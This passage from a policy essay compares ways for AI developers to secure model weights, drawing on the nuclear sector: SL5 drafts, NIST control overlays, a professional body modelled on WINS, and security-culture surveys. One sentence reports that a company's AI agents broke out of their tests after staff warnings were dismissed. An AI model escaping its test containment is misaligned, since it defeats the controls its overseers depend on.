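Thiergart and colleagues began with measures that take years to prepare. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. Some of the measures would be painful. For example, developers would have to use encrypted physical media for large transfers of weights between sites. Thiergart and colleagues concede in their draft that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several locations.

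This makes the draft more useful for planning than for reviewing most developers today. Quillmere would fail much of it and learn nothing new, since it already knows that SL3 is far from SL5. But the architects of its next data centre could use the draft now, because shielding is much easier to include in the design than to add to a finished building.

Peer reviewers could also fill a gap in the draft. Under the US government rules it adapts, an official approves each secure room, but the draft leaves approval to the company's own chief security officer or site manager. An outside team could at least tell the board whether that approval was justified.

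The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is taking a broader approach. According to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, NIST plans five sets of security controls for different uses of AI, including one for developers. Like the Nuclear Security Series, they will be voluntary. Anyone can join the online discussion of the drafts, which is much quicker than asking every member state. Even so, by October 2026 the project page listed a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for developers.

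That outline, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), assumes that a breach would have a moderate impact. This may be right for a shop that uses AI to forecast sales, but it would be much too low for a model whose theft could help terrorists, so a developer should not treat the predictive AI controls as protection against spies. NIST has also drafted a profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). Its comment period was 45 days, compared with the IAEA's 120.

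The IAEA's separation of principles from technical detail would work well for AI developers, provided that they update the technical notes every few months. Consensus is harder to reproduce, because a text that ten companies wrote quickly has less authority than one that governments negotiated. Customers could give the companies' text some authority by naming a security level in their contracts, as nuclear suppliers do with INFCIRC/225.

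### A professional body for AI security staff

The SL5 Task Force already has about a fifth as many people as WINS had in 2010, and its participants seem willing to discuss difficult problems with people from other companies. Its host could turn it into a permanent forum. The expected results listed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* include a roadmap, prototypes of new security measures and lasting collaboration between developers and the US government.

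The Institute would be a better host than the Frontier Model Forum if smaller developers are to join, because the Forum has no start-up members. A government agency could offer better threat information, but foreign specialists would probably stay away. Any host would have to be stricter than WINS about membership. Open membership is fine for reading a guide, but discussions of recent break-ins must be limited to a smaller group whose identities and employers the host has confirmed.

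WINS has a yearly income of about €3.9 million. If six large developers equally funded a body with the same income, each would pay about €650,000 a year. They can afford that, but a body that depends on six companies may hesitate to criticise them. Like WINS, it could also take money from charities and governments, and it could cap each company's contribution, perhaps at a tenth of the budget.

Its first product could be a library of trusted security tools and guidance, open to everyone. In Gekker and colleagues' survey of AI security specialists, this project had the highest cost-effectiveness score, followed by a specification for testing defences against the most capable attackers. A library reveals little to a thief and would help start-ups that cannot afford a large security team. It needs regular maintenance, though, or people will follow advice that no longer works.

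An AI security certificate should expire after about two years, whereas someone who passed an exam on guarding a nuclear site ten years ago probably still knows most of what matters. The certifying body could certify reviewers first, as Nilsson and colleagues proposed for IPPAS.

The organisation that runs best-practice workshops should leave the certification of companies to another body, such as the industry consortium that Mitch and colleagues designed. If one organisation did both, a security manager might hesitate to describe a mistake at a workshop to people who would later decide on the company's certificate.

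### Security culture at AI developers

Little published evidence shows what staff at AI developers think of security. No developer seems to have published a survey of its security culture, and most of what outsiders know comes from former employees or employees who spoke anonymously.

The American firm Gladstone AI collected some of the earliest accounts in an investigation coordinated with the State Department. In The Washington Times (2024), its founders described researchers who worked on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks. One security official reportedly saw no need to worry about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembled the developer's own. This view is close to the belief that no credible threat exists, which the IAEA warns about most in its model. The official's reasoning is also poor, since a careful thief would hide the theft.

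*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quoted a researcher whose colleagues joked that theirs was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of it. Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone, talked to more than 100 specialists for the report, but they chose whom to quote and were arguing for much tighter security. They also acknowledged that most developers had improved somewhat since their first investigation. Their stories show that some staff had careless habits, but not how common those habits were.

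The evidence about OpenAI is more recent. Five people told Reuters that staff had warned about security for years, and that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many unrelated projects. The company replied that it keeps its most sensitive work separate and under strict controls, that the shared code does not include model weights, and that it invests heavily in security. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees also raised an alarm months before the company's agents broke out of their tests in July. Executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time.

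In these accounts, employees noticed the problem and spoke up. OpenAI might have received a green rating on an ordinary survey because its employees seemed vigilant. If the accounts are right, the weakness was in how managers responded. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a tense competition. AI developers should therefore survey managers separately and ask staff what happened the last time they raised a concern.

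Outside assessors have to rely on what companies write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI's framework 50 per cent for risk culture, partly because it mentioned surveying employees. But the quoted survey asks employees how AI will develop, so it doesn't show whether they follow security practices such as locking their screens. The framework scored 75 per cent for encouraging staff to speak up, based on its promises to protect whistleblowers. Those promises are useful, but they are weak evidence that staff believe they would be protected.

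*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors directly examine a company's safety and security culture, as well as its models and hardware. It argues that knowing how a company makes decisions helps an auditor judge how far to trust other information from the company.

An AI developer could use the IAEA's self-assessment method almost unchanged, including the confidential survey, the interviews and the three colours, but the team would need new indicators. It might ask whether staff would question a colleague who wanted access to weights for no clear reason, rather than whether they challenge a stranger without a badge. It could then compare the answers with how many such requests staff actually refused. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers similarly concluded from the recording device that AI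 companies need tighter controls on what employees can see.

A culture programme would do less about commercial pressure. One former OpenAI researcher, who admitted he was guessing, told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders probably understood the risk of espionage but expected no serious punishment for bad security. If he was right, more training would not have changed their minds.

### Four tests

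The table compares the mechanisms as ways for developers to improve their own security. "Works without verification" means a mechanism would still help if no outsider checked the results. "Safe to share" concerns what a thief could learn from the material a mechanism produces. The ratings are judgements, and the rating for review missions depends heavily on how well the convener vets its reviewers.

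| Mechanism | Works without law | Works without verification | Safe to share | Cheap to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review missions | Mostly, though competition law makes companies cautious | Yes for finding weaknesses, no for reassuring outsiders | General lessons only, after repairs | Fairly: about five posts for ten developers, plus the hosts' time |
| Written guidance | Yes, but companies can ignore it | Partly, as nobody knows who follows it | Yes, if it omits details of particular sites | Yes, as drafts already exist |
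| Professional body like WINS | Yes | Yes for learning, but certificates need supervised exams | Guides yes, incident discussions only among confirmed members | Yes, at a few million dollars a year |
| Culture self-assessment | Yes | Yes, if managers want honest answers | The method yes, the results rarely | Yes, a small internal team could begin |
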